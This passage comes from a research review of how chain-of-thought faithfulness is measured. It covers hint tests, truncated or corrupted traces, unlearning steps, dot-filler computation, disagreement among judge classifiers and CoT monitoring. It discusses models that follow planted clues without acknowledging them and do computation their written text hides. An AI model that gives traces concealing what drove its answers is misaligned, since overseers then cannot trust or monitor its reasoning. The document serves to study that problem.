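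Omitting the clue also does not make the rest of the trace false. The clue might lead a model to examine option C more closely, find a good argument for it and choose it for that reason. Nwadike and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava (2025), who argue that many faithfulness tests confuse whether the trace helped cause the answer with whether it is a complete account. The objection is fair, but the trace is still incomplete, because a reader who wants to know why the model changed its answer needs to know about the clue.

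### Tests without a planted clue

Planted clues are artificial, so testers also look for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. A tester asks "Is the Volga longer than the Danube?" in one conversation and "Is the Danube longer than the Volga?" in another. If the model answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong, yet each trace may read like a reasonable comparison. The model may even have given the rivers different lengths in the two traces. If the model consistently answers yes to both questions in such pairs, its answers probably depend on something other than the lengths that appears in neither trace, such as a tendency to say yes to questions of this form.

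The tester has to rule out ordinary mistakes here too. A model that gets each version of the question right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will answer yes to both in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of pairs and no to both in another 9%. A few pairs with two yes answers are therefore weak evidence of bias, but many more of them than pairs with two no answers, over repeated attempts, would suggest bias.

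Contradictions that point to unfaithful reasoning are uncommon, but they matter more when a system generates many solutions and keeps one. If 1% of reasoning traces are unfaithful, 1,000 attempts at a problem will include about ten unfaithful traces, and the system may keep one of them if it selects for persuasive writing.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, describe a test that starts from the reasons the model gives. The tester finds the factor that the trace presents as decisive, changes it in the prompt and asks again. Suppose a model recommends a hotel because it is close to the station. If it still recommends the hotel when the prompt puts it ten kilometres away, the stated reason was not decisive. Pres and colleagues score a pair of prompts as

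score = 0 if the trace explains the difference in behaviour, and −1 if it does not

This test finds stated reasons that had no effect, but it misses influences that the model left out, which a hint test can find. If a model chose the hotel partly for its location and partly because its name came first in the list, but mentioned only the location, it would pass this test. A hint test based on the order of the list could catch the omission.

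### Changing the trace

Testers can also leave the question alone and interfere with the reasoning. Each result has more than one possible meaning:

| Change | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | The model may have needed the missing part | The model had already settled on the answer, or can finish the work without writing |
| Insert an error | The text can steer the answer | The model ignored the text, or noticed the error |
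| Paraphrase the trace | The exact wording may have carried information | The meaning was enough, or the model did not need the text |
| Remove one step | The model may have needed that step | The step was unnecessary, or the remaining text makes up for it |
| Erase a step's content from the model itself | The model probably used that information | The model did not use it, had other grounds for the answer, or the erasure failed |

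Lanham and colleagues tried the first three changes on a model with 175 billion parameters. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 traces for each question. The traces averaged four sentences.

In the test that cut a trace short, the model was given none of the trace, then one sentence, then two, and so on, and answered each time. A curve plotted how often this answer matched the one given after the complete trace, against the fraction of the trace kept. The score was the area above the curve. Suppose the answers match 40% of the time with no trace, then 50%, 70% and 90% after one, two and three sentences, and 100% after all four. The area under the curve is 0.70, so the score is 0.30. A score of 0 means the trace never changed the answer.

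To insert an error, the researchers had another model write a faulty version of one sentence in the trace, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the task is to find what share of all the people own at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. When the faulty sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%. Since 6% was not an option, it picked 4.67%, one of the two nearest options. The error in the trace clearly changed the answer, even though the correct figure was still in the question.

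Scores for the two tests varied greatly between subjects:

| Questions | Score, trace cut short | Score, error inserted | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

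On the algebra problems in AQuA, the trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* therefore overstates the result when it concludes from this work that the answer did not depend on the written steps. That conclusion does fit ARC Easy, but the low score there is not evidence of a misleading explanation, because the model could answer 96% of the questions without a trace and so had little need of one.

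The LogiQA results show why accuracy cannot replace these tests. The written reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but LogiQA's score on the tests was the second highest of the eight tasks. The reasoning must have changed many answers, making nearly as many wrong as it corrected.

Inserting an error into the reasoning can make the tester underestimate or overestimate how much the model relies on it. If the model corrects the error in the next sentence, the answer stays the same even though the model was attending closely to its trace. If the answer changes, the test shows that the model will follow a false statement placed in its reasoning, but the model may have based its original answer on something else. Lanham and colleagues also estimate that about 80% or more of the inserted sentences contained a plausible mistake, so some of the unchanged answers may have come after insertions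 that were not errors.

The paraphrasing test checked whether a model was storing useful information in its choice of words or punctuation, where a human reader would miss it. Another model reworded the openings of the traces without seeing the questions, and the original model continued from there. Its accuracy hardly changed, so it probably did not depend on the particular wording. The researchers did not reword whole traces, because the last sentence usually states the answer.

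They then repeated the comparison of answers with and without a trace on models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets of questions, the trace changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the largest model. They describe the largest model's reasoning as less faithful. But a trace also changes fewer answers once a model can answer without it, even if the model's explanation is accurate.

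*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) applied the same measure to 100 GSM8K problems, counting a trace as faithful if the model gave a different answer when told to answer directly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.27 with one attempt per problem and 0.891 with five. A difference between the runs, perhaps in how the software extracted the answers, seems more likely to explain the increase than the extra attempts, which Mehta credits. The procedure generated every attempt in the same way and tested each one separately, so extra attempts should have made the average more precise rather than tripling it.

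### Removing single steps

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models by deleting one sentence at a time. They call the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer "necessity", and the share that lead to the same answer on their own "sufficiency". They combine the two as

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

On 486 medical questions, removing a sentence from Claude Opus 4.6's written reasoning changed its answer less than 2% of the time. This rate, called necessity, was 0.1% for GPT-5.4 when it classified film reviews as positive or negative. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning "decorative". They describe the reasoning of OpenAI's o4-mini as genuine because its necessity on the reviews was 88.3% and its sufficiency was 1.6%, which gives a score of 0.87.

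Repetition could explain much of the first result. For a review that read only "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote several sentences that all treated slowness as a fault. Any one of them was enough for the answer "negative", so no single sentence was necessary, even though all of them could have been real reasons for the answer. A medical trace has a similar problem if its last sentence names the diagnosis. Deleting an observation from the middle leaves the diagnosis in place, and the model only has to copy it.

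The result for o4-mini looks doubtful for another reason. Each review has only two possible answers, so a model that guessed at random after seeing one sentence would match its original answer about half the time. o4-mini's match rate of 1.6% suggests that the software often failed to get a usable answer from the shortened trace. If it counted those failures as changed answers, they would have raised the model's score for genuine reasoning.

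Basu and Chakraborty considered a related problem with Kimi-K2.5, which was right on only 3% of the reviews when told to answer without reasoning. They tried three prompt formats, got 0% each time, and concluded that the model could not answer correctly without its reasoning steps. But a model guessing between the two answers should be right about half the time, so scores near zero point to a problem with the output, whatever the prompt.

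*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids the copying problem by corrupting a step and deleting everything after it, so no later sentence can restore the original conclusion. Basu and Chakraborty use tasks such as tracking nested brackets and arithmetic, and only traces that led to correct answers. They alter each trace in up to five places to find the "reasoning horizon", the position where a corrupted step has the most influence. They put this horizon at 70% to 85% of the way through the trace, and report that influence vanishes there. If so, a model may write the last part of its trace after it has settled on the answer, even when it needed the earlier part.

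### Unlearning what a step says

Deleting a sentence from the page does not delete it from the model. If a trace about whales loses the sentence "whales are mammals", the model still knows that whales are mammals. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore tried to remove the information from the model's parameters:

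1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with a trace and again without one. The researchers keep the question only if the two answers agree.
2. They train a copy of the model to make the nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers in one sentence of the trace less probable. The training adjusts only a part of the network that earlier research linked to stored facts.
3. The altered copy answers the question without a trace.
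4. They repeat this with a fresh copy for each sentence.

The whole trace counts as faithful if at least one of these copies gives a different answer. A second measure shows how much a particular step i mattered:

effect of step i = p(original answer, original model) − p(original answer, model without step i)

If the probability of the original answer falls from 0.80 to 0.35, the step has an effect of 0.45.

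Tutek and colleagues tested four models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They found that between 22% and 71% of traces were faithful, and this share was higher than the share found by inserting errors in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. They describe their figures as a lower bound. When no answer changes, the trace may be unfaithful, but the training may also have failed to remove the information, or the model may have had a second way to reach the answer.

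The figures could also be too high, because the training can damage the model in other ways. To check this, the researchers asked each altered copy 20 other questions from the same set. On average, between 94.8% and 99.5% of the answers stayed the same, depending on the model and the set. Even so, each trace gives the training several chances to change an answer by accident. On the science questions in OpenBookQA, 3.9% of one model's other answers changed. If accidental changes are just as common on the original question, there is an 18% chance of at least one for a trace of five sentences. This model's reported faithfulness was 68.6%, so accidental changes could account for part of that figure but not most of it.

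A further check supports the method by showing that the training changed the models' written reasoning as well as their answers. The altered copies wrote new traces, and a judge model assessed whether these supported a different answer than before. Among the cases it examined, in which the copy's answer had changed both with and without a trace, 67% to 94% of the new traces did.

People could not easily tell which reasoning steps affected the model's answer, and a step can seem central to the argument even when the model relies on something else. The researchers showed participants 100 steps and asked how strongly each supported the answer. The correlation between their ratings and the steps' measured effects on the answer was 0.15. It rose to 0.27 when the researchers left out steps whose removal had made the original answer more likely.

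The method needs access to the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot use it to test most commercial systems. Arithmetic is harder to unlearn than facts, so the method cannot yet show much about mathematical traces. It also covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace. For those questions, it shows whether the trace contains information that the model uses when it answers without writing one, but not that the model worked through the written sentences in order.

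### Wrong or meaningless intermediate text

If a trace helps because of its content, replacing it with nonsense should remove the benefit. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) tested a milder change by putting faulty solutions in the examples shown to a model. One solution took the numbers 32 and 42 from a problem about chocolates and correctly subtracted one from the other, although that step didn't help solve the problem. Models shown such examples kept most of the benefit of ordinary worked solutions.

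The faulty examples still used the right names and numbers, and each step followed from the one before. The model could therefore have learned from them to work in small, relevant steps, and then written correct steps of its own. The experiment is better evidence of what a model learns from examples than of whether it uses its own written reasoning.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using traces that recorded the steps of a standard search algorithm. Because the algorithm has exact rules, software could check every step. Models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and still found a correct path. The researchers then trained models on traces unrelated to the maze being solved. These models performed about as well, and in some cases did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

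This is strong evidence that intermediate text can improve a model's answers without meaning what it appears to mean. A reader who understood the search algorithm would have drawn false conclusions about how these models found the path. But the models had never learned ordinary language, and they learned their traces for a single kind of task. A general language model has already learned much about how words and numbers relate before its reasoning training starts, and it may use that knowledge when it processes its own trace. The television example suggests that it can, since changing one percentage led the model to a different calculation and answer.

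Pfau and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, replaced the written reasoning with a row of dots. Models trained this way on artificial number problems solved some that they could not solve when they had to answer immediately. A model does more computation for every token it processes, so even meaningless tokens can help it work on a problem. However, learning to use the dots was difficult and required specially designed training.

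Without such training, dots do not seem to help. Lanham and colleagues replaced their model's traces with strings of dots of many lengths and saw no gain in accuracy, much as Wei and colleagues had found in 2022. The experiment by Pfau and colleagues shows that a model can do useful computation that its written text doesn't reveal. It doesn't show that ordinary models do this, but a tester can no longer assume that a longer trace includes all the computation that led to the answer.

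### Is a trace an explanation?

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), by Barez and colleagues, argues that researchers should stop assuming that a chain of thought makes a model interpretable. The paper estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. The share was 38% for medical AI (16 of 42 papers) and 63% for autonomous systems (17 of 27). The samples for these two fields are small, but they show that the assumption is common where a wrong explanation could do harm.

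The structure of language models is another reason to doubt that their written reasoning shows how they reached an answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes that models carry out many computations in parallel across the network, which may limit how accurately any sequence of sentences can represent those computations. A perfect account of everything the model computed is probably too much to ask, since people don't give one of their own thinking either. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares written reasoning to a person thinking aloud, which often, but not always, gives some insight into the person's reasoning.

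METR suggests treating the trace as a tool the model uses rather than as a description of its reasoning. A person who multiplies two long numbers on paper may leave out much of her thinking, but if she can't do the multiplication without the paper, the important intermediate results will be on it. Likewise, a trace should be most informative when the model can't do the task without one.

The clues in the usual hint tests are far too easy for this. METR copied three of them and found that every model it tested could work out the indicated answer without writing anything, so it wrote 131 new clues of varying difficulty. One was a fake record of a software change, in which the expected answer was the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR measured the probability each model gave to the clue's answer when it had to answer immediately, and counted the clue as needing written reasoning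 if that probability was 1% or less.

They also used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one requires the model to acknowledge that it used the clue, while the relaxed one also accepts reasoning that shows every major step in working the clue out. For example, if the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", the model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, and later add 7 to get 23. This fails the strict definition because the model invents a dream instead of acknowledging the clue, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows both steps.

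Under the strict definition, the models were unreliable even with difficult clues. Under the relaxed one, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 attempts with clues that needed a trace. Part of this result follows from the design, because a model that can decipher a clue only by writing has to do some of the work in the text. The more important finding is that people could read that work, which the design did not guarantee.

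METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the question, the trace and the answer but not the clue, and asked whether the model had solved the problem or used a clue. The judge caught 99.3% of the cases with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without one. It did almost as well when the clue was trivial and the trace didn't mention it. A missing derivation can reveal that a model used a clue, even if the model never admits it. But a single flag is weaker evidence than these rates suggest. If a tenth of all traces involved a clue, about a quarter of the judge's flags would be false.

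The models often ignored the clues, so METR wrote an unusual prompt to make them use the clues more. METR acknowledges that the prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often. Other work supports the general pattern. Emmons and colleagues, in a 2025 study separate from the one on legibility and coverage, found that unfaithful traces occur mostly on easy tasks. Dhoot repeated the experiment with 11 models from six families in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. The rate at which the models followed hints without acknowledging them was far above the baseline for simple hints, but close to it for hints that required calculation.

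*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* points out that even a model that needs its written reasoning to reach an answer may also use reasoning that it never writes down. Similarly, someone who needs paper to multiply may have picked the numbers on a hunch that the paper doesn't record.

Nwadike and colleagues hold that soundness supports claims about reasoning ability more directly than faithfulness does, while faithfulness matters more for the quality of the explanation. A sound trace shows that the model can produce a correct argument, which a faithful trace may not do because it can record a bad method.

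The guess about 8,633 is a hard case for this claim. The trace proves that 89 is a factor and is evidence that the model can multiply, but not that it can find a factor, because the question supplied 89 and the model only had to check it. A sound trace therefore supports a claim about an ability only if it demonstrates that ability.

This can mislead a tester across a whole benchmark. Suppose a model guesses on 400 such questions and gets 100 right, with a correct multiplication each time. Another model finds the factor in 100 cases and leaves the rest unanswered. Both have 100 right answers with sound traces. If the tester removes the options and asks for the factors of similar numbers, the second model should still solve about a quarter of the questions and the first almost none. She can then tell the models apart without knowing how either reached its original answers.

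The claim by Nwadike and colleagues is stronger for problems that ask for a proof. There the argument is the task, so a lucky idea followed by a valid proof deserves full marks. But the model may have memorised the proof, so a tester would need to see sound proofs of new theorems before crediting it with the ability to find proofs. If a model repeatedly reasons soundly on new questions whose answers are hard to guess, that can support a claim about its ability, even if we don't know whether each trace shows how it reached its answer.

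Written reasoning can be sound without being faithful, so its soundness doesn't show a tester what the model relied on. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and writes a correct calculation showing that the applicant's income is too low. If the model actually based its decision on her postcode, every step could still be sound, but the model might also reject a neighbour whose income is high enough.

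## How reliable are the measurements of faithfulness?

Scoring a hint test requires deciding whether a trace acknowledges the clue. "The professor suggests B, so I choose B" clearly does. "The professor suggests B, and my own analysis also gives B" is harder to classify, because the trace mentions the clue but presents the answer as independent work. Researchers usually use software to make this decision, and the choice of software can greatly change the faithfulness rate.

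### Three classifiers on the same traces

Young (2026) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, using 10,276 traces from 12 open-weight models answering questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. In every trace, the model had switched to a wrong answer that a clue pointed to. The clue was a professor's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, an answer key in the question's metadata, a note about what the automatic grader expects, or an answer from a database accessed without permission.

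Three classifiers then decided whether each trace acknowledged the clue:

| Classifier | How it works | Traces counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Searches for 38 phrase patterns, such as "professor suggests" | 74.4% |
| Pipeline | Accepts every trace with a match, and has three language models vote on the rest | 82.6% |
| Sonnet judge | Has Claude Sonnet 4 read every trace | 69.7% |

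Under its instructions, the Sonnet judge decides whether the clue was "load-bearing", meaning that the trace uses it as a reason for the answer. A trace that mentions the clue only to dismiss it or check it independently does not count. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion study of the same traces, prints these instructions and shows that the three models in the pipeline received them too. But those models received only the traces in which the software had found no matching phrase. The pipeline therefore counts any mention of the clue that the software matches and requires reliance on the clue only in the remaining traces, so its rate can never be lower than that of pattern matching alone.

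The 74.4% figure for pattern matching is doubtful. Young's results for each model are consistent with that figure, but the results for each kind of clue imply about 82%. If 82% is right, the three voting models added less than one percentage point to the pipeline's rate.

Most of the gap between the pipeline and the Sonnet judge comes from the difference between mentioning a clue and relying on it. Both standards are reasonable. Any mention is enough to warn a reader that the prompt contained a clue, but a reader who wants to know why the model chose B needs more. The sentence about the model's own analysis may mislead that reader, because the model gave a different answer without the clue. The Sonnet judge reads only the trace, so it can't confirm that the model relied on the clue.

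The Sonnet judge is sometimes more lenient than the pipeline. In one trace, the model wrote that answer D seemed most consistent with "the expected format". The patterns didn't match this phrase, but the judge counted it as a reference to the answer key in the metadata. For metadata clues, the judge alone accepted 297 traces and the pipeline alone accepted 151.

### The professor's opinion, worked through

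The two classifiers differed most on the 2,034 traces from cases in which the model had adopted a professor's answer:

| | Sonnet judge: faithful | Sonnet judge: unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pipeline: faithful** | 1,095 | 883 | 1,978 |
| **Pipeline: unfaithful** | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| **Total** | 1,097 | 937 | 2,034 |

The pipeline classified 1,978 of the 2,034 traces (97%) as faithful, while the Sonnet judge classified 1,097 (54%) as faithful. They agreed on 1,149 traces (56.5%), of which both classified 1,095 as faithful and 54 as unfaithful.

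That agreement sounds moderate, but two classifiers that accept many traces will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each classifier kept its own acceptance rate but picked traces at random:

chance agreement = 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 = 0.537

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

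The table shows that the two sets of verdicts are related, even though kappa is close to 0, the level of chance. The pipeline accepted all but two of the traces that the Sonnet judge accepted. If it had accepted those two as well, with both acceptance rates unchanged, kappa would still have been only 0.064. Kappa is low almost entirely because the pipeline is less strict than the judge. McNemar's test rules out chance as the explanation for this difference in strictness, since 883 traces were accepted only by the pipeline and 2 only by the judge.

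On the clue about the model's own earlier answer, the classifiers often disagreed about which traces were faithful, as well as how many. The pipeline accepted 68.6% of those 650 traces and the Sonnet judge accepted 35.5%. Kappa was 0.11, although those rates would allow a value of up to 0.40. The pipeline alone accepted 267 traces, and the judge alone accepted 52. The two agreed most on the clue about the automatic grader, where the pipeline accepted 80.6%, the judge accepted 77.7%, and kappa was 0.42.

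Young had no human labels for these traces, so the study can't show which classifier makes fewer mistakes. It does show that a difference of 43 points can arise without any change in the models' behaviour.

### Rankings and headline ranges

If a stricter classifier lowered every model's rate by the same amount, comparisons between models would survive. The table gives the rates for five of the 12 models:

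| Model | Pattern matching | Pipeline | Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the pipeline and seventh with the Sonnet judge. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90, so 12 models are too few to show how stable the rankings are.

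*Lie to Me* reports that faithfulness ranges from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models, based on the Sonnet judge's classifications. When the pipeline classifies the same traces, the range is 37.1% to 98.9% and a different model ranks first. The models differ widely with either method, and Seed-1.6-Flash ranks last with all three classifiers. Young also states that rankings stay stable across classifiers, but the reversals in ranking contradict this.

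Other conclusions in *Lie to Me* also depend on the classifier. The study reports that DeepSeek's newer model is more faithful than DeepSeek-R1, but the improvement is 15 points with the Sonnet judge and only 3 with the pipeline. The study also finds that models are especially unlikely to acknowledge social pressure, such as a professor's opinion, but with the pipeline, the professor's opinion has the highest acknowledgment rate of the five clues. The two results are consistent if models nearly always mention the professor but often claim to have reached the same answer on their own.

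The 39% that Chen and colleagues reported for DeepSeek-R1 is harder to compare with Young's 74.8%. Both studies used a Sonnet model as the judge, but Young's clues were more explicit and the version of DeepSeek-R1 may have been different, so we can't attribute the gap to the classifier alone.

### Influence without a mention

Even a classifier that caught every mention of a clue could wrongly label a trace unfaithful, because the clue can shape its steps without appearing in it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace compresses a vast computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. A trace that omits the clue may therefore be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

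They began with an ordinary hint test on three small models. The hint was a professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, or black squares that marked the suggested option. By the usual standard, about 80% or more of the traces were unfaithful in every combination of model, hint and question set. They then ran other tests on these supposedly unfaithful traces.

One test replaced the whole trace with three dots and counted the trace as faithful if the answer changed. On the science questions in ARC-Easy, 58 of 95 traces (61%) from Llama-3.2-3B passed when the clue was the black squares, and 61 of 158 (39%) passed when it was the professor. But none of Gemma-3-4B's 83 traces passed when it followed the professor on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions.

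Zaman and Srivastava also used the unlearning test of Tutek and colleagues, which often gave higher rates. With the professor's opinion on ARC-Easy, 54 of 83 traces from Llama-3.2-3B passed (65%). For Llama-3-8B, 25 of 28 passed (89%), but the model had 318 supposedly unfaithful traces. The other 290 could not be used, because many were empty or garbled and because the test requires the model to give the same answer with and without a trace. The 89% is therefore poor evidence about this model's traces in general.

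These tests check whether the trace helped produce the answer, whereas a hint test checks whether the trace reveals a known cause of that answer, so a trace can pass one and fail the other.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many omissions disappear if the model gets more attempts. They drew 128 traces for each question and kept the n traces that led to the clue's answer. If c of these mention the clue, the chance that a random selection of k traces includes at least one mention is

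faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, and the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and the black squares, the score hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness. They argue that if mentions were just lucky draws, the score would grow in a similar way for every clue.

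But chance can produce the same contrast. In single attempts on ARC-Easy, Gemma-3-4B mentioned the professor in 246 of 1,427 cases (17%) and the metadata in 10 of 2,282 (0.4%). If every attempt had those probabilities, 16 attempts would include at least one mention of the professor 95% of the time and of the metadata 7% of the time. The difference in starting rates is enough to make one curve steep and the other almost flat. Someone who reads a single trace would still have an 83% chance of seeing no mention of the professor.

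Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the influence that a clue has through the trace from the influence it has directly. The researchers took traces that never name the clue and measured p, the probability that the model gives the clue's answer. In these formulas, the model wrote the "old trace" without the clue and the "new trace" with it:

direct effect = p(clue, old trace) − p(no clue, old trace)

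indirect effect = p(no clue, new trace) − p(no clue, old trace)

Suppose p starts at 0.10. It rises to 0.30 if the tester adds the clue to the prompt but keeps the old trace, and to 0.45 if she leaves out the clue but swaps in the new trace. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35, so the new trace moves the model towards the clue's answer even without the clue in the prompt.

When the clue was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata, which gives the answer outright, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. But for the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata was negative, which means its new traces made the clue's answer less likely.

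These results support the objection. A trace that doesn't mention the professor may still have carried the professor's influence, so the omission doesn't prove that the trace played no part in the answer. But a trace that influences the answer can still explain it badly. In one of the paper's examples, a model given a clue reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear of obstacles. That argument may well have affected the answer, but a reader would not learn from it why the model had stretched the meaning of the phrase. Some of the indirect effect may also come from the model copying an answer stated in the new trace.

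### Comparing the measures with one another

When tests disagree about the same trace, it would help to know the true reason for the answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, tries to create cases where that reason is known by editing what a model has stored. Suppose a model answers that Rihanna is not a researcher because it has stored that she is a singer. An explanation that cites her singing is faithful, and one that gives her a different occupation is not. The paper scores each measure by how often it rates the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one, so guessing would score 50%. It finds that replacing a trace with a single set of three dots gives more reliable results than replacing it with a long row of dots. As with LLM judges of proofs, a measure that ranks every pair correctly can still be too strict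 or too lenient, and so give the wrong rate of faithful explanations.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) instead compares eleven detection methods against expert labels. Experts marked more than 1,000 traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful, gave their reasons, and identified the steps at fault. The comparison measures whether a method agrees with careful readers, who can't observe the model's computation either.

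In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness also improves its results on others. In their method, FaithMATE, the model writes several reasoning traces for each question, and software scores them with one measure. Training then makes traces like the highest-scoring one more likely and, in one version, traces like the lowest-scoring one less likely. The researchers trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on science and logic questions.

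They used six measures. Four alter the trace by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with dots. The fifth is unlearning. The sixth, CC-SHAP, checks whether the words in the question that influence the answer also influence the trace. It takes so much computing that they used it only for evaluation. They left out hint tests, citing Young's work, because the results depend on how the tester identifies an acknowledgement of the hint.

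| Training target | Measure used afterwards | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four text tests | Unlearning | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Unlearning | The text tests and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 (85%) |
| One of the four text tests | Another text test | 96 of 144 (67%) |

If training had no consistent effect on the other measures, about half of the cases would improve by chance. The measures therefore seem to have something in common, but the text tests are not interchangeable. Training for the inserted-mistake test made the paraphrasing result worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model does well on the inserted-mistake test if its answer changes when the trace changes, and on the paraphrasing test if its answer stays the same when the wording changes. A model that becomes more sensitive to every change can therefore do better on the first test and worse on the second.

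Sun and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the more reliable training target. However, the more effective training method raised scores by an average of only 0.020, on scales that run from −1 or 0 to 1. Accuracy on the science questions also rose by 6 to 8 points, so the training changed more than faithfulness. A useful control would be to train on pairs of traces chosen at random and see whether the scores rise anyway.

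One of their examples shows why a higher score may not mean a more faithful model. When asked for a good way to improve health, Qwen2.5-7B chose a spa trip both before and after training. The trace from before training included a reason against that choice, that a spa trip might not improve health. The trace from after training instead included a fact supplied with the question, that rest is good for health. The second trace supports the answer better, but the model may only have learned to write better justifications. Sun and colleagues say they tested how much the measures agree under training, not whether any of them is valid.

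### What a faithfulness figure must state

A figure such as "75% faithful" means little unless its publisher explains what counted as an acknowledgement. Young recommends publishing the judge's full prompt and giving a range from at least two classifiers. The judge's error rates also matter. Zaman and Srivastava compared their judge's labels with their own for 100 traces and found 80% agreement. Their published rates imply that 16 of the traces acknowledged the clue, and that the judge found only 5 of these and wrongly flagged 9 others. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with their labels 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and unlearning tests on traces that contained none of the clue's words and found the same overall pattern. But in a hint test, a judge this poor could not identify which traces were faithful.

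The report should also identify which text the classifier read and how much of it. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found the clue in 93.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces and in none of its final answers. The Sonnet judge received at most 8,000 characters (roughly 2,000 tokens) of each trace, taken from the beginning and the end. For three of the models, the median trace was longer than 2,800 tokens, so the judge could have missed an acknowledgement in the middle.

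An overall rate also depends on the mix of clues, because clues that a model follows more often contribute more cases. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's rate is 89.9% when every case counts equally, but 74.6% when each of the five clues counts equally. With the same judge, the second method moves Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to third. Reporting a separate rate for each clue, along with the number of cases, avoids this problem. Readers also need the exact wording of the clues, the model version, and the number of runs used to decide whether a clue had changed an answer.

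When the clue was a professor's opinion, 12 models switched to the suggested answer 2,034 times, based on comparing one run with the clue and one without. About 97% of the traces mentioned the clue. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 54% presented it as a reason for the answer, but nobody had checked its judgments on these traces against human labels.

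## What weakens written reasoning as evidence in the newest models?

A reasoning trace is most informative when the model could not have found the answer without writing the trace. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, needs no trace to solve many problems that earlier models could not solve without one. It also often writes very little, and is far better than its predecessors at shaping what it writes when prompted to.

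### Harder problems without a trace

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent analysis, tested Astra on 37 sets of questions. The prompt told the model to answer immediately, and it used no hidden reasoning tokens. The table compares its accuracy on six of the sets with that of GPT-5.5, which also answered without a trace:

| Questions | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
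| GSM1k (school arithmetic) | 84% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The comparison isn't exact, because Astra received a different instruction and had one attempt per question instead of eight. These differences probably don't explain a rise from 1% to 55%.

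Young used GPQA Diamond in hint tests, and Anwar and colleagues used it to score traces. Astra gets about nine in ten of these questions right without writing any reasoning, so a tester can't assume that its trace contributed to its answer.

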